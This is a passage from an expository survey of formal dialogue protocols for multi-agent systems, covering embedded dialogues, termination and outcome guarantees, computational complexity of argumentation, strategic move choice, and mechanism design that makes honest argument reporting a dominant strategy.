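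McBurney and Parsons took the idea of a control layer from Rohit Parikh's game logic, in which one player sometimes chooses the game alone. They require everyone's consent instead. They also assume that the agents have already agreed to take part at the control level, so that no further dialogue is needed to decide whether to hold each control dialogue.

They also suggest simple triggers for starting a dialogue, such as asking for a deliberation whenever an agent believes that the group must decide on an action. McBurney and Parsons argue that agents that can generate each type of dialogue can therefore generate all combinations. This holds for carrying out a given combination, but an agent must also judge whether an interruption is worth the delay, and these triggers don't help it do that.

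Later, in a survey of the field, McBurney and Parsons compared three ways to represent combinations of dialogues. Reed's frames allow iteration, sequence and embedding. McBurney and Parsons's own framework also lets dialogues run in parallel. The more abstract RASA framework, by Miller and McBurney, allows all four types of combination for any interaction protocol, not only dialogue games.

### Rules for an inner dialogue

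Commitments are the hardest thing to carry over from one dialogue to another. According to McBurney and Parsons's survey, commitments from the inner dialogue may take priority over those from the outer one, or the reverse. Suppose North had asserted during the deliberation that the battery was at fault. If the outer commitment took priority, the inquiry could not change North's position, so there would be little point in holding the inquiry. For factual questions, the inner dialogue's result should normally take priority.

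The agents also have to decide how much of the inner dialogue to carry over. If they keep only the conclusion, they lose the reason for it, and North cannot tell whether a later voltage reading should reopen the question. If they keep every premise, South may be bound in the deliberation by something it mentioned only in passing. A reasonable compromise is to carry over the conclusion with a reference to the inner dialogue's record.

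McBurney and Parsons let any agent refuse an inner dialogue. This protects South from endless questioning, but it also lets South assert that the alternator is at fault and then refuse to discuss the evidence. In the deliberation rules of Hitchcock and colleagues, an agent must defend a challenged assertion or retract it. A designer could borrow this rule and treat South's refusal as a retraction.

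When one dialogue is embedded in another, the outer dialogue cannot resume if the inner one never ends. McBurney and Parsons distinguish regular termination, when a dialogue achieves its objective, from irregular termination, when it stops before that. For example, an agent negotiating with several sellers at once may abandon the other negotiations as soon as one succeeds. An agent could keep track of which dialogues it is in by adding a dummy statement to its commitment store when it joins a dialogue and withdrawing it when it leaves. McBurney and Parsons leave open the question of when a dialogue is certain to end, which is already a problem for a single protocol.

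McBurney and Parsons let participants leave any dialogue at any time, but if an agent leaves an inner dialogue, the outer one has to continue without an answer. Their definition of a sequence doesn't cover this case clearly, because the second dialogue starts only after the "normal completion" of the first. Yet in their example, the next dialogue starts even though the persuasion dialogue before it closed with neither side convinced. An implementer should specify what happens after a failure. For example, North and South could set a deadline for the inquiry and agree to hire a van if they miss it.

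The framework also sets no limit on nesting. The inquiry could lead to a persuasion dialogue about whether the voltmeter works, which could lead to a request for its service record, and so on. The simplest remedy is a fixed maximum depth. Another remedy is to forbid agents from opening a dialogue of the same type and topic as one that is still open. With *k* types and *n* topics, nesting could then go at most *k* × *n* levels deep. This limit is too high to be practical, since five types and ten topics would allow 50 levels.

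### Legitimate and illegitimate shifts

Walton and Krabbe call a change from one type of dialogue to another a dialectical shift. Roughly, a shift is legitimate if it serves the purpose of the original conversation and the participants accept it, and illegitimate if it hinders that purpose or one participant makes it secretly. North and South's shift to an inquiry is legitimate because they need the answer to choose a repair.

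Now suppose they are still arguing about the cause, and North threatens to stop lending South its forklift unless South stops blaming the alternator. If South gives in, the record will show that they agree about the battery, even though South agreed only to keep using the forklift.

An offer, like a threat, can take the place of an argument. A speaker who offers a deal when the conversation calls for an argument commits the fallacy of bargaining. But Wells and Reed, in *Knowing when to bargain*, think that moving from persuasion to negotiation can be valuable when the participants cannot persuade each other. They define a protocol for each type of dialogue and a method for making the move. The participants can then reach a practical settlement even though they still disagree.

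If North and South cannot agree on the cause, they can reasonably agree to replace the cheaper part first and share the cost if that fails. Neither should accept that the battery is at fault in return for an extra hour with the van, because the garage would then replace a part that may be sound. A designer could prevent such trades by letting an embedded negotiation add promises, but not factual claims, to the outer dialogue's commitment stores.

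McBurney and Parsons prefer to let participants decide for themselves which combinations are acceptable. In their example, a buyer and a seller of used cars disagree about the criteria for choosing a car:

1. The seller argues for make, then engine condition, then number of owners.
2. The buyer accepts make. He rejects engine condition because he cannot check it without taking the car apart, and wants to use mileage instead.
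3. They argue about the third criterion. The seller wants number of owners, and the buyer thinks that mileage and age matter more.
4. The buyer opens a negotiation inside this persuasion dialogue. He offers to accept number of owners instead of age if the seller accepts mileage instead of engine condition.
5. The seller agrees, and the persuasion dialogue resumes and closes immediately.

McBurney and Parsons say that Walton and Krabbe would not consider this embedding valid. The participants consented to it, but the buyer made a poor bargain. They were discussing how the buyer should choose a car, so he could have used both mileage and age without the seller's permission. Instead, he gave up age in return for the seller's agreement that he could use mileage.

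Consent also gives little protection against threats, since South may consent to a negotiation because it fears losing the forklift. McBurney and Parsons exclude this case by assuming that their agents are reasonable and that nobody can force them to accept a statement. Labelling each dialogue with its type still helps, because if the persuasion game has no locution for threats, North has to ask openly for a negotiation before it can threaten South, and South can refuse.

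*Argumentation based modelling of embedded agent dialogues* (2006) aims for a stricter test than consent. It attaches supporting information to the arguments that agents exchange and gives that information a meaning for each type of dialogue. It then uses the information to define necessary and sufficient conditions for starting and accepting a legitimate shift from one type to another. But the information relates to each agent's own theory, so competing agents may find such conditions as hard to verify as a rule about sincerity.

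### Two systems with inner dialogues

Black and Atkinson's deliberation protocol assumes that the agents have already settled any dispute about the facts. In *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion*, Riley, Atkinson and colleagues (2012) describe a system they built that lets agents hold inquiries while they reason about what to do. Like Black and Atkinson's protocol, it uses arguments that appeal to values, and it extends an existing model to allow a wider range of them. They demonstrate the system on a case study and present it as a test-bed for experiments. The case study shows that a program can combine inquiry with reasoning about what to do, but not that the inquiries lead to better decisions.

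A recent system for language models uses a much looser kind of embedding. In *HEDGE*, Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) designed a shared memory for multi-agent debate, in which several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They trained the component that chooses what to remember on simulated debates among three to six agents. The agents speak in a fixed order for at most 15 rounds, and on each turn an agent may propose, support, refute, question, revise, summarise or retrieve evidence.

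If an agent refutes a claim or disagrees strongly, the simulator opens a conflict-resolution dialogue, which continues until the agents reach a consistent interpretation or an explicit resolution. The simulator does not need the agents' consent to open this dialogue, so no agent can avoid a challenge by refusing to discuss it. Afterward, the simulator summarizes the outcome in the shared memory, and the main debate resumes.

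Each of these inner dialogues uses one of the 15 rounds. This limits how many the agents can hold, but an implementer would still need to limit how long each one lasts. Later speakers can build on the summary, but it may be false, because the agents can settle a conflict by agreeing on the wrong answer. Abaskohi and colleagues warn that an incorrect claim in the shared memory may influence later rounds or create a false consensus.

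With GPT-4o-mini, HEDGE was on average 5.0 percentage points more accurate than the strongest competing multi-agent system across seven benchmarks. The largest gain, 8.2 points, was on questions with conflicting evidence. These figures measure the whole memory system, and the conflict-resolution dialogues are part of the simulator that produced its training data. Testing whether those dialogues help would require training the memory component on simulated debates without them and comparing the results.

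## Checking that a protocol ends and gives a predictable outcome

Embedding makes it especially important for a designer to know that a protocol always ends. But a protocol that stopped every conversation after one move would pass that test, so there is more to check. McBurney and Parsons, in *Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, list thirteen requirements, drawing partly on the criteria by which researchers judge automated auctions. They fall roughly into five groups:

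| Group | Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Dialogue purpose | the system has a stated objective, and its rules help to achieve it |
| | Individual purposes | participants can pursue their own aims within that objective |
| | Self-transformation | participants can change their preferences and retract commitments |
| Fairness | Formal inclusiveness | the rules exclude no agent that is qualified and willing |
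| | Fairness | the rules treat everyone equally, or state openly where they do not |
| | Transparency | everyone knows the rules beforehand, including which commitments bind outside the dialogue |
| Verifiability | Externalization | the rules refer only to what participants say, never to their mental states |
| | Soundness of argumentation | the system follows a specific theory of argument, at least at the outset |
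| Resolution | Encouragement of resolution | the rules help the dialogue to reach its normal end |
| | Rule-consistency | the rules cause no deadlocks and no cycles of repeated moves |
| | Discouragement of disruption | the rules deter moves such as saying the same thing again and again |
| Cost | System simplicity | the rules are as simple as possible, and each locution has a specific function |
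| | Computational simplicity | taking part requires as little computation as possible |

Some of these requirements conflict. If South may retract anything at any time, it could concede that the van's brakes are unsafe, retract this once North has built an argument on it, concede it again when North objects, and so on. A ban on retraction would stop this, but South could then never correct an honest mistake. McBurney and Parsons want participants to have a right to retract, "although not necessarily always unconditionally", and they expect the right balance to vary with the application. Allowing one retraction per statement would end the cycle, but it would disadvantage an agent whose evidence really changes twice.

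Simplicity conflicts with several of the other requirements. A purchase game with only offers and acceptances is simpler than one with eleven locutions, but buyers cannot use it to explain their preferences.

McBurney and Parsons also considered requiring negotiations to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would benefit one participant without harming another. They left this out because they thought free and willing agents would reach such outcomes anyway if the protocol met the other requirements. This doesn't follow, because consent shows only that each agent prefers the deal to no deal. North and South might willingly trade noon today for tomorrow morning even though hiring a courier, which neither has mentioned, would have suited both better.

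### A protocol simple enough to analyse

The Toulouse and Liverpool group studied its own simple protocols in unusual detail. In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (2002), Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud defined the protocols and proved that the dialogues end. They extended the analysis in *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (2003).

Each agent reasons from its own belief base and the other agent's commitments. As in Black and Hunter's inquiry system, beliefs and arguments have preference levels, where 1 is the strongest. The agents agree on these levels. An argument attacks another by contradicting one of its premises, but the attack fails if the target is strictly stronger.

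An agent's attitudes determine what it may assert and what it may accept:

| What the agent needs | Attitude when asserting | Attitude when accepting |
|---|---|---|
| an argument for p | confident | credulous |
| an argument for p, and no stronger argument for not-p | careful | cautious |
| an argument for p in its grounded extension | thoughtful | sceptical |

The careful and thoughtful attitudes are both stricter than the confident one, but neither is stricter than the other. Suppose North thinks the van is free at noon because it usually is. The booking sheet, which is better evidence, shows that the van is taken, but North saw the manager cancel that booking. If North is careful, it does not say that the van is free, because its argument that the van is taken is stronger. If North is thoughtful, it may say that the van is free, because the cancellation defeats the argument from the booking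 sheet.

In the persuasion protocol, agent A tries to persuade agent B of p:

1. A asserts p.
2. B accepts p if its attitude allows. Otherwise B asserts not-p if its attitude allows that, and challenges p if it does not.
3. If B has asserted not-p, the agents return to step 2 with their roles reversed and not-p in place of p.
4. If B has challenged p, A asserts the premises of an argument for p, and the agents go through step 2 for each premise in turn.
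5. B accepts p if it now can. If not, the dialogue ends.

The dialogue also ends if an agent repeats a move. The protocol has no *retract* move, so it doesn't fully meet the self-transformation requirement.

### Why the dialogues end, and how soon

Every attitude requires a speaker to have an argument for what it asserts, so the agents can always answer a challenge, which rules out one kind of deadlock. The dialogue must also end, as Black and Hunter's inquiries must, because the agents have finite belief bases and cannot repeat moves.

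On its own, this proof allows extremely long dialogues, because agents can assert sets of statements and a belief base of 20 statements has more than a million subsets. But Parsons and colleagues show that the limit is much lower. When B challenges p, A gives premises that it already believes or that B is committed to. If B challenges one of these premises, A can only offer that premise as its own support. If B still cannot accept it, B can only repeat the challenge, which ends the dialogue.

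The agents go through the premises at most once. The length of an information-seeking dialogue grows at most in proportion to the size of the answering agent's belief base. For persuasion, the limit depends on the larger of the two belief bases, and for inquiry on the two combined. *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues*, by Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, sets out a typical information-seeking dialogue in which the agents make six moves plus three for each premise, so an argument with ten premises takes 36 moves.

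The dialogues are short partly because the agents cannot argue in any depth. A cannot offer a second argument if B rejects the first, or question the grounds for a stronger counterargument from B. The agents can change each other's minds only by supplying new information. In an example from Parsons and colleagues, one speaker persuades another that Henry Kissinger is a bad man by citing evidence that the other had not seen. The protocol could not represent a listener who already knew the evidence and came to give it more weight.

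A more permissive protocol lets agents start a new persuasion dialogue about a premise. Parsons and colleagues prove that such dialogues can be nested arbitrarily deep, as long as the agents have something new to say. They also prove that the two agents can swap positions and still disagree. Suppose North persuades South that the van's brakes are unsafe. South later mentions that a mechanic called Lee serviced the van on Monday. North knows that Lee always replaces worn brakes, so it stops believing that the brakes are unsafe. South doesn't know this about Lee, so it still believes what North told it.

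### Endless challenges

In a protocol without such limits, a dialogue can continue forever although every move is legal:

- p.
- Why p?
- Since q.
- Why q?
- Since r.
- Why r?

A ban on repetition does not prevent endless challenges, because each challenge is about a new statement. The dialogue ends only if the speaker runs out of new reasons, so the designer also has to limit the available premises. Parsons and his co-authors ban repetition and limit the premises. An earlier protocol from the same group let agents ask about any statement at almost any point. Parsons and colleagues point out that two agents could prolong that dialogue indefinitely by asking about arbitrary formulas.

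Both limits have drawbacks. A strict ban on repetition prevents North from making a claim again after new evidence has made it more convincing. The ban can also end a dialogue before the agents have given their reasons. Limiting premises to a fixed base excludes information that arrives during the conversation, such as a call from the garage with the results of a brake test. And when the listener challenges a premise in the base, the speaker cannot support it further, so the listener must either accept or reject it.

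A designer could instead appoint a referee that can shift the burden of proof. After several challenges, the referee would tell South to give a reason for doubting North's latest premise or accept it. This allows new premises, but both agents have to trust the referee, and its discretion makes the outcome harder to predict. A mechanical rule would be more predictable but easier to exploit. If the burden always shifted after three challenges, North could defend its claim with three easy steps and save its weakest premise for the fourth.

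### An agreement that the protocol misses

The persuasion protocol can end without agreement even when the agents' pooled beliefs settle the question. Suppose White believes q and q → p, both at level 1, and Black believes ¬p at level 2. White's beliefs give a level 1 argument for p. Any argument against its premises has to use ¬p, so it is weaker. For example, ¬p and q → p together imply ¬q, but only at level 2. The pooled beliefs therefore support p.

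Suppose that both agents are careful when asserting and cautious when accepting. The dialogue goes like this:

1. White asserts p.
2. Black cannot accept p, because White has not yet given an argument for it. Black has an argument for ¬p, so it asserts ¬p.
3. White cannot accept ¬p, because it has a stronger argument for p. The rules therefore tell it to assert p. White has already done so, and the repetition ends the dialogue.

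White never mentions q or q → p. (This assumes that Black does not count the bare claim p as an argument for itself, which is also how Parsons and his co-authors treat bare claims in one of their proofs.)

If Black had asked "why p?" at the second move, White would have given both premises. Black's arguments against them are weaker, so it could have accepted both premises and then p. But the protocol lets Black challenge p only if it cannot assert ¬p. White can therefore persuade Black if Black has no view on p, but not if Black weakly believes ¬p.

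A designer could fix this case by requiring agents to challenge a claim before they contradict it. But Black might then reject White's argument without stating its own, and White would not find out why.

### When the order of moves changes the outcome

A protocol has outcome determinism if the agents' starting beliefs and the rules fix the outcome, whatever legal moves the agents choose. In *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues*, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) use an abstract example to show that their protocols lack this property.

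In a version with the delivery agents, North wants to convince South that some parts will arrive today. North believes that the customer has paid, that this means both the van and a courier will go, and that either would deliver the parts. South believes that the van will go but that the firm never sends both. All these beliefs are equally strong.

If North first argues that the van will bring the parts, South accepts the conclusion. If North first argues that the courier will bring them, South rejects the argument because it has a reason to think that the van will go and the courier won't. But North's argument has also given South a reason to think that the courier will go and the van won't, so if North then switches to the argument about the van, South rejects that too. The result depends on which argument North gives first, although the parts would arrive either way.

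The protocols can also produce an agreement that the pooled beliefs do not support. In another version of the delivery example, North believes that the van is loaded and that a loaded van leaves at noon. Only North knows that the van's permit has not arrived, and only South knows that the van cannot leave without one. Both facts are more certain than North's reason for thinking that the van will leave. North asserts that the van will leave, South asks why, and South accepts the answer.

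Parsons and colleagues describe two views of these results. If agents are supposed to use clever tactics, it is good that their choices affect the outcome. If a protocol should work like a well-designed auction, the outcome should depend only on what the participants know. They lean towards the second view but accept that the right choice depends on context.

They also propose a test for whether the order of moves can affect the outcome. If the agents always agree on exactly the statements that their pooled beliefs support, the order cannot matter, because the pooled beliefs are the same whatever anyone says. This part of the proof is sound. They claim the converse too, that if the order doesn't matter, the agents must agree on exactly those statements. They reason that any other agreement would have failed if someone had put forward the argument against it.

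The permit example suggests that this is too strong. South may only accept North's claims, challenge them or, if it has an argument for a claim's negation, assert that negation. It has no argument that the van will stay, so it cannot mention its rule about permits. The outcome is then predictable even though the pooled beliefs do not support it. A designer should therefore check separately whether the outcome is predictable and whether it matches the pooled beliefs.

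Agents must disclose more for the outcome to match their pooled beliefs. They could state everything they believe, but this is inefficient. Parsons and colleagues suggest that agents should answer each challenge with every argument they have, state every rule that might supply the next step, and stop taking strict turns. Parsons and colleagues had not found a systematic way to identify the smallest set of statements the agents would need to share.

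### Short dialogues can still take a long time

A limit on the number of moves does not limit the time an agent needs to choose each one. The agents reason in propositional logic, which combines simple statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". Parsons and colleagues calculate how hard the agents' reasoning tasks are in the worst case:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Do these beliefs imply p? | co-NP-complete |
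| Is there an argument for p with consistent premises? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this argument for p contain no unnecessary premises? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does any argument attack this one? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The first task is hard because confirming that beliefs imply p means showing that no combination of true and false statements makes the beliefs true and p false. Thirty simple statements have over a billion such combinations. Shortcuts often exist, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

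To find an argument, an agent must also choose a consistent subset of its beliefs and check that this subset implies p. Problems that ask whether something exists that passes a test covering every case belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Parsons and his co-authors prove that finding an argument is as hard as any problem in this class. They show that a program that could find arguments could also solve a standard Σ₂ᵖ problem, which is to decide whether some of a formula's variables can be given values that make it true whatever values the others take.

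Π₂ᵖ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" reversed. For example, showing that an argument has no attackers is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

An agent's attitudes therefore affect how much it has to compute as well as the quality of its assertions. A careful agent only has to look for arguments for and against the statement itself. A thoughtful agent also has to look for attacks on its argument and attacks on those attacks.

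As in negotiation, restricting the agents to simple if-then rules reduces the computation but also limits what they can express. These are worst-case results, so agents with only a few relevant beliefs may have no difficulty.

### Should the rules require rational beliefs?

The case for enforcing only coherence rests partly on Prakken's view, following the philosopher Lauri Carlson, that logic determines when a statement is true and a dialogue system determines when an utterance is appropriate. An utterance is appropriate if it furthers the purpose of the dialogue, so a false or insincere claim can still be a coherent reply.

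McBurney and Parsons don't require agents to be rational, partly because nobody can fully verify rationality. They also object in principle to imposing a code of correct thought, citing the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's view that science progressed despite such codes. The first reason is much stronger, because even if Feyerabend was right about science, a delivery firm might still want its scheduling agents to check their claims.

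However, rules about belief make some guarantees possible. Parsons and colleagues call an agent reliable if it would accept everything it can assert. An agent that is confident when asserting but cautious when accepting isn't reliable, since it can assert things it has better reasons to reject. More surprisingly, an agent that is thoughtful when asserting but cautious when accepting isn't reliable either. In the booking example, such an agent could tell others that the van is free but would not accept the same claim from them.

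Matching attitudes avoid this problem. If both agents are careful and cautious, one can convince the other of p only if it believes p more strongly than either agent believes not-p. If both are thoughtful and sceptical, p must be acceptable to both after the dialogue. In both cases the agents may still be wrong because they lack information. Parsons and colleagues add that an agent with a strong enough motive can lie.

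Simon Parsons wrote the list of requirements with McBurney, and it includes a protocol that Parsons had co-written as an example that breaks the rule about mental states.

The two positions can be reconciled because these guarantees hold for any agents that have the right attitudes, whether the attitudes are part of the protocol or of each agent's strategy. Rival companies could use a protocol that enforces only coherence and treat the guarantees as conditional on how their agents behave. A company that enforces the attitudes on its own agents should still check whether those attitudes prevent useful contributions, since a confident agent can save time by making a reasonable claim and looking for a full defence only if someone objects.

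### Checking a protocol by computer

Proofs by hand are practical for very simple protocols, but more complicated ones may need automated checking. Hunter's *Analysis of Dialogical Argumentation via Finite State Machines* (2014) gives an algorithm that takes the rules and a starting situation and builds a map of every dialogue that could follow. Each point on the map records what the agents privately hold, what is on the public record, and whose turn it is, and arrows represent the possible moves.

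In one example, the first agent believes a and the second believes not-a. On each turn, an agent puts its own claim on the record and deletes the other's. The map has only three points: the start, a on the record, and not-a on the record. The arrows go from the start to a, then back and forth between a and not-a. None leads to an end, so this dialogue can never finish.

In another of Hunter's examples, each agent removes an argument from its private store after using it, so the agents run out of moves and the dialogue ends.

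Hunter proves that the algorithm builds the map correctly and that the map represents exactly the finite dialogues that the rules allow from that starting situation. A designer can therefore use the map to check whether a dialogue can end and whether it must. But the method requires a finite set of statements, so it cannot represent a speaker who keeps inventing new premises. Each map also covers only one starting situation. If two agents could each hold any combination of 20 possible beliefs, there would be over a trillion starting situations. A designer could test a sample of these, but would need a general proof to be sure about the rest.

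## How agents choose moves and which rules resist manipulation

A protocol determines which moves are legal, but a legal move can still be a bad one. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) gives a courtroom example. A prosecutor says that the police found the suspect's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the suspect replies that somebody had stolen it. When the prosecutor adds that nobody else was near the scene, the suspect says that he was at a place called facility A. This alibi gives the prosecutor a new argument that the card was not stolen, because nobody can enter facility A without an ID card.

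### Looking ahead

An agent can choose a move by searching a tree of possible dialogues, in which each branch is a legal move. It works back from the end of each dialogue, assuming that the opponent will always pick its own best reply. The tree grows quickly, since five legal moves per turn allow nearly ten million dialogues of ten moves. A bigger problem is that the agent doesn't know all of its opponent's arguments, so some of the opponent's replies are missing from the tree.

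North therefore needs a model of what South may know. Daub (2016), in *An Automated Planning Approach for Generating Argument Dialogue Strategies*, treats persuasion as a planning problem and models the opponent as several possible sets of beliefs, each with a probability. Suppose North has two arguments for getting the van at noon, one about its customer and one about cost. South can defeat the customer argument if it knows that the customer is away, and the cost argument if it knows that a courier is free. North thinks there is a 50% chance that South knows only that the customer is away, a 20% chance that it knows only that a courier is free, and a 30% chance that it knows neither. The customer argument then has a 50% chance of success and the cost argument an 80% chance, so North should use the cost argument. Daub also warns that an argument can be useful to the opponent, as the alibi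 was to the prosecutor.

An agent's model of its listener should change during the dialogue. In *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), an agent talking to a person assigns a probability to each possible state of that person's beliefs. After presenting an argument, it raises the probability of the states in which the argument's premises and conclusion hold, and lowers the rest. The size of the change depends on how much the person trusts the argument. In one example, the agent argues for b from a and a → b, and the person gives this argument a trust value of 0.6, which makes the state that fits the argument more probable than the other three. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) models the listener's concerns as well as beliefs, since a person can accept an argument without caring about it.

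Rules of thumb need much less computation. In a competitive dispute, two obvious ones are to say as little as possible and to say everything. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, use small abstract examples to show that neither is always right. In a version with the delivery agents, North wants to establish that the van will be back by one o'clock:

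- **Saying little works better.** North can argue that the round is short, or that the van will take the ring road, which is fast. Only South knows that the ring road has a new toll gate, which will delay a van without a pass. If North mentions only the short round, South has no answer. If North mentions the ring road, South can argue that the van will be late.
- **Saying everything works better.** North argues that the round is short. South can answer that the fuel light is on, so the van will have to stop, and that Monday's queues will make it late. North can prevent this by adding at the start that a tanker fills the vans at the depot on Mondays.

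North's statement about the ring road is the more serious mistake because the game has no *retract* move, whereas North could still mention the tanker on its next turn. This supports the general advice in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) to use as few arguments as possible at each turn and keep the rest confidential.

### When hiding an argument pays

Agents can also gain by never revealing an argument at all. Suppose the van has broken down, and North wants South to pay for the repair. The garage has its own agent, and the three of them have these arguments:

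- A (North): South should pay, because the van broke down on South's round.
- B (South): South should not pay, because the part had worn out long before.
- C (the garage): The part was not worn, because the service record shows a new one last week.
- D (North): The record proves nothing, because it belongs to the firm's other van.

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. If North reveals both its arguments, the grounded extension (the arguments that survive when one starts from the unattacked ones) is:

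1. F(∅) = {D}, since only D has no attackers.
2. F({D}) = {B, D}, since D defends B against C.
3. F({B, D}) = {B, D}, so the procedure stops.

A fails, and South does not have to pay. If North hides D, the result is different:

1. F(∅) = {C}, since nothing now attacks C.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}, since C defends A against B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so A stands.

South now has to pay because of a record for the wrong van, although North has said nothing false.

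### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

Strict attitudes can determine a dialogue's outcome in advance, but only if the agents obey them. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, is instead the search for rules under which participants produce a good outcome by acting in their own interest. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applied it to Dung's graphs.

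In Rahwan and Larson's mechanism, all agents report their arguments simultaneously, and the outcome is the grounded extension of the reported arguments. Rahwan and Larson assume that someone can check whether an agent really has an argument, much as courts punish perjury. An agent can therefore hide arguments but not invent them. Honest reporting is a *dominant strategy* if an agent can never do better by reporting something else, whatever the others report. If this holds for every agent, the mechanism is *strategy-proof*.

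One argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. For example, D indirectly defeats A if D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Rahwan and Larson first consider agents that want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. They prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for every agent if no agent has arguments that directly or indirectly defeat each other. This holds because a new argument can overturn an accepted one only by defeating it directly or indirectly, so an agent that meets the condition never loses an accepted argument by reporting another of its own.

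North fails the condition. But if North only cares how many of its arguments are accepted, it gains nothing by hiding D, because one is accepted either way (D if it reports both, A if it hides D). Rahwan and Larson's example has a fifth argument. Here, that could be a second claim by North, that South should also pay for a replacement van, which B also attacks. Hiding D would then get A and the new claim accepted, whereas honesty would get only D accepted.

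Rahwan and Larson also claim the converse, that the mechanism is strategy-proof only if the condition holds. However, their proof covers only the five-argument graph, and the four-argument dispute is a counterexample. In that dispute, D indirectly defeats A, but North never gets fewer arguments accepted by being honest than by hiding D, whatever South and the garage report.

Most people in North's position would care about winning the repair money, not about how many of their arguments succeed. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé therefore give each agent one *focal argument* that it wants accepted. Honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone if no agent has an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument. South and the garage meet this condition because they have only one argument each. North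 does not, because its focal argument is A and it wins by hiding D.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If North also had an unanswerable argument against B, A would stand with or without D, and North could safely report everything.

Rahwan and colleagues also consider agents that can invent arguments. Their result then needs a further condition: no argument an agent lacks could directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. North fails this condition too, because C defends A, and if the garage said nothing, North could gain by making up the service record itself. Few real disputes would meet the condition, since it requires that nobody else could say anything in an agent's defence.

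Even the condition on hiding is hard for a designer to check in advance, because the path from D to A includes other agents' private arguments. Not knowing those arguments also makes manipulation harder, since North may not know that D will hurt it until it hears from South and the garage. If the agents report simultaneously, North has to decide whether to hide D before it hears from them, but a protocol with turns would let it listen first.

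Standards less cautious than the grounded extension can also require the mechanism to choose between outcomes, because a graph can have several preferred extensions. Pan, Larson and Rahwan show in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that, in general, no strategy-proof mechanism can make this choice without bias.

### Whether difficulty protects anyone

Even when a player could gain by manipulating the game, working out how might be too hard. In the game that Governatori and colleagues analyse, two players share some rules and keep others private, and each turn a player must add rules that make its own claim follow. Checking whether a claim follows takes time proportional to the size of the theory, but choosing which rules to add is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With 25 private rules, a player has over 33 million possible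 sets to choose from.

Maher proves the same result for disputes that the grounded extension decides, and considers two kinds of cheating. In espionage, a player learns all the opponent's arguments. In collusion, the players secretly agree who will win but have to make the dispute look normal.

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Find a set of arguments that puts the player ahead this turn | NP-complete |
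| Collusion: find a legal sequence of moves that ends in the agreed win | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Espionage: find a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that each task in the table is harder than the one above it. Maher calls the game resistant to corruption because cheats must solve a harder problem than honest players do. The idea comes from research on elections that are hard to manipulate.

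This computational difficulty is weak protection in practice, and Maher himself calls it only a "potential barrier". A player with ten private arguments has only 1,024 sets to try. A spy can also benefit from learning a single argument, even without a strategy that is certain to win. In the courtroom example, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri imagine that the suspect bribes the prosecution's agent to withhold the argument that nobody else was near the scene. The suspect then never has to mention facility A, and no one has to solve a hard problem.

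Governatori, Maher and Olivieri also consider standards of play and audits, which seem more promising. An auditor who could read North's belief base after the dispute would see that North had withheld D. But as with sincerity rules, rival companies may not agree to such an inspection.

### A listener who can hear only two arguments

Sometimes the main limit is the listener's time. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who must choose between two speakers' positions. The question has five independent aspects, and each favours one speaker or the other. The right decision is the position that at least three aspects favour.

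Both speakers know all five aspects, but the listener knows none of them and has time for only two arguments. An argument reveals one aspect that favours the person speaking, so speakers can hide evidence but cannot lie. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rules that lead to the wrong decision in the fewest of the 2⁵ = 32 possible cases, counting a case as half a mistake if the listener has an even chance of being wrong.

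If only Speaker 1 talks and wins by presenting any two arguments, the listener makes ten mistakes, one for each case in which exactly two aspects favour him. The listener can reduce this to four by requiring both arguments to come from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from aspects 4 and 5. If the speakers present one argument each at the same time, the minimum is five mistakes. If Speaker 2 can reply to Speaker 1, it is three, under this rule:

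| Speaker 1 argues from aspect | Speaker 2 wins only by replying with aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Speaker 1 wrongly wins if only aspects 1 and 2 favour him. He argues from aspect 1, and Speaker 2 cannot give the required reply because aspect 2 is against her. He also wrongly wins if only aspects 3 and 4 favour him. He wrongly loses if only aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour him, because Speaker 2 has a winning reply whichever of them he argues from. The listener decides correctly in the other 29 cases.

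Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 is a good enough reply to the other. This is compatible with all the aspects counting equally, because a reply also reveals something about the replies that the speaker did not give. If Speaker 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the listener can infer that aspect 2 favours Speaker 1, because otherwise she would have used it. Speaker 1 then has two aspects in his favour and needs only one of the remaining two, so there is a 75% chance that he is right. If she answers with aspect 2, the chance is only 20%, because Speaker 1 would have started with a different argument if he had one that she could not answer.

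People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities. An opponent had shown that it had worsened in Bangkok, and the students could reply with equally good evidence about Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. This small survey measured which reply people expect to be persuasive, so it doesn't show that listeners reach better decisions this way.

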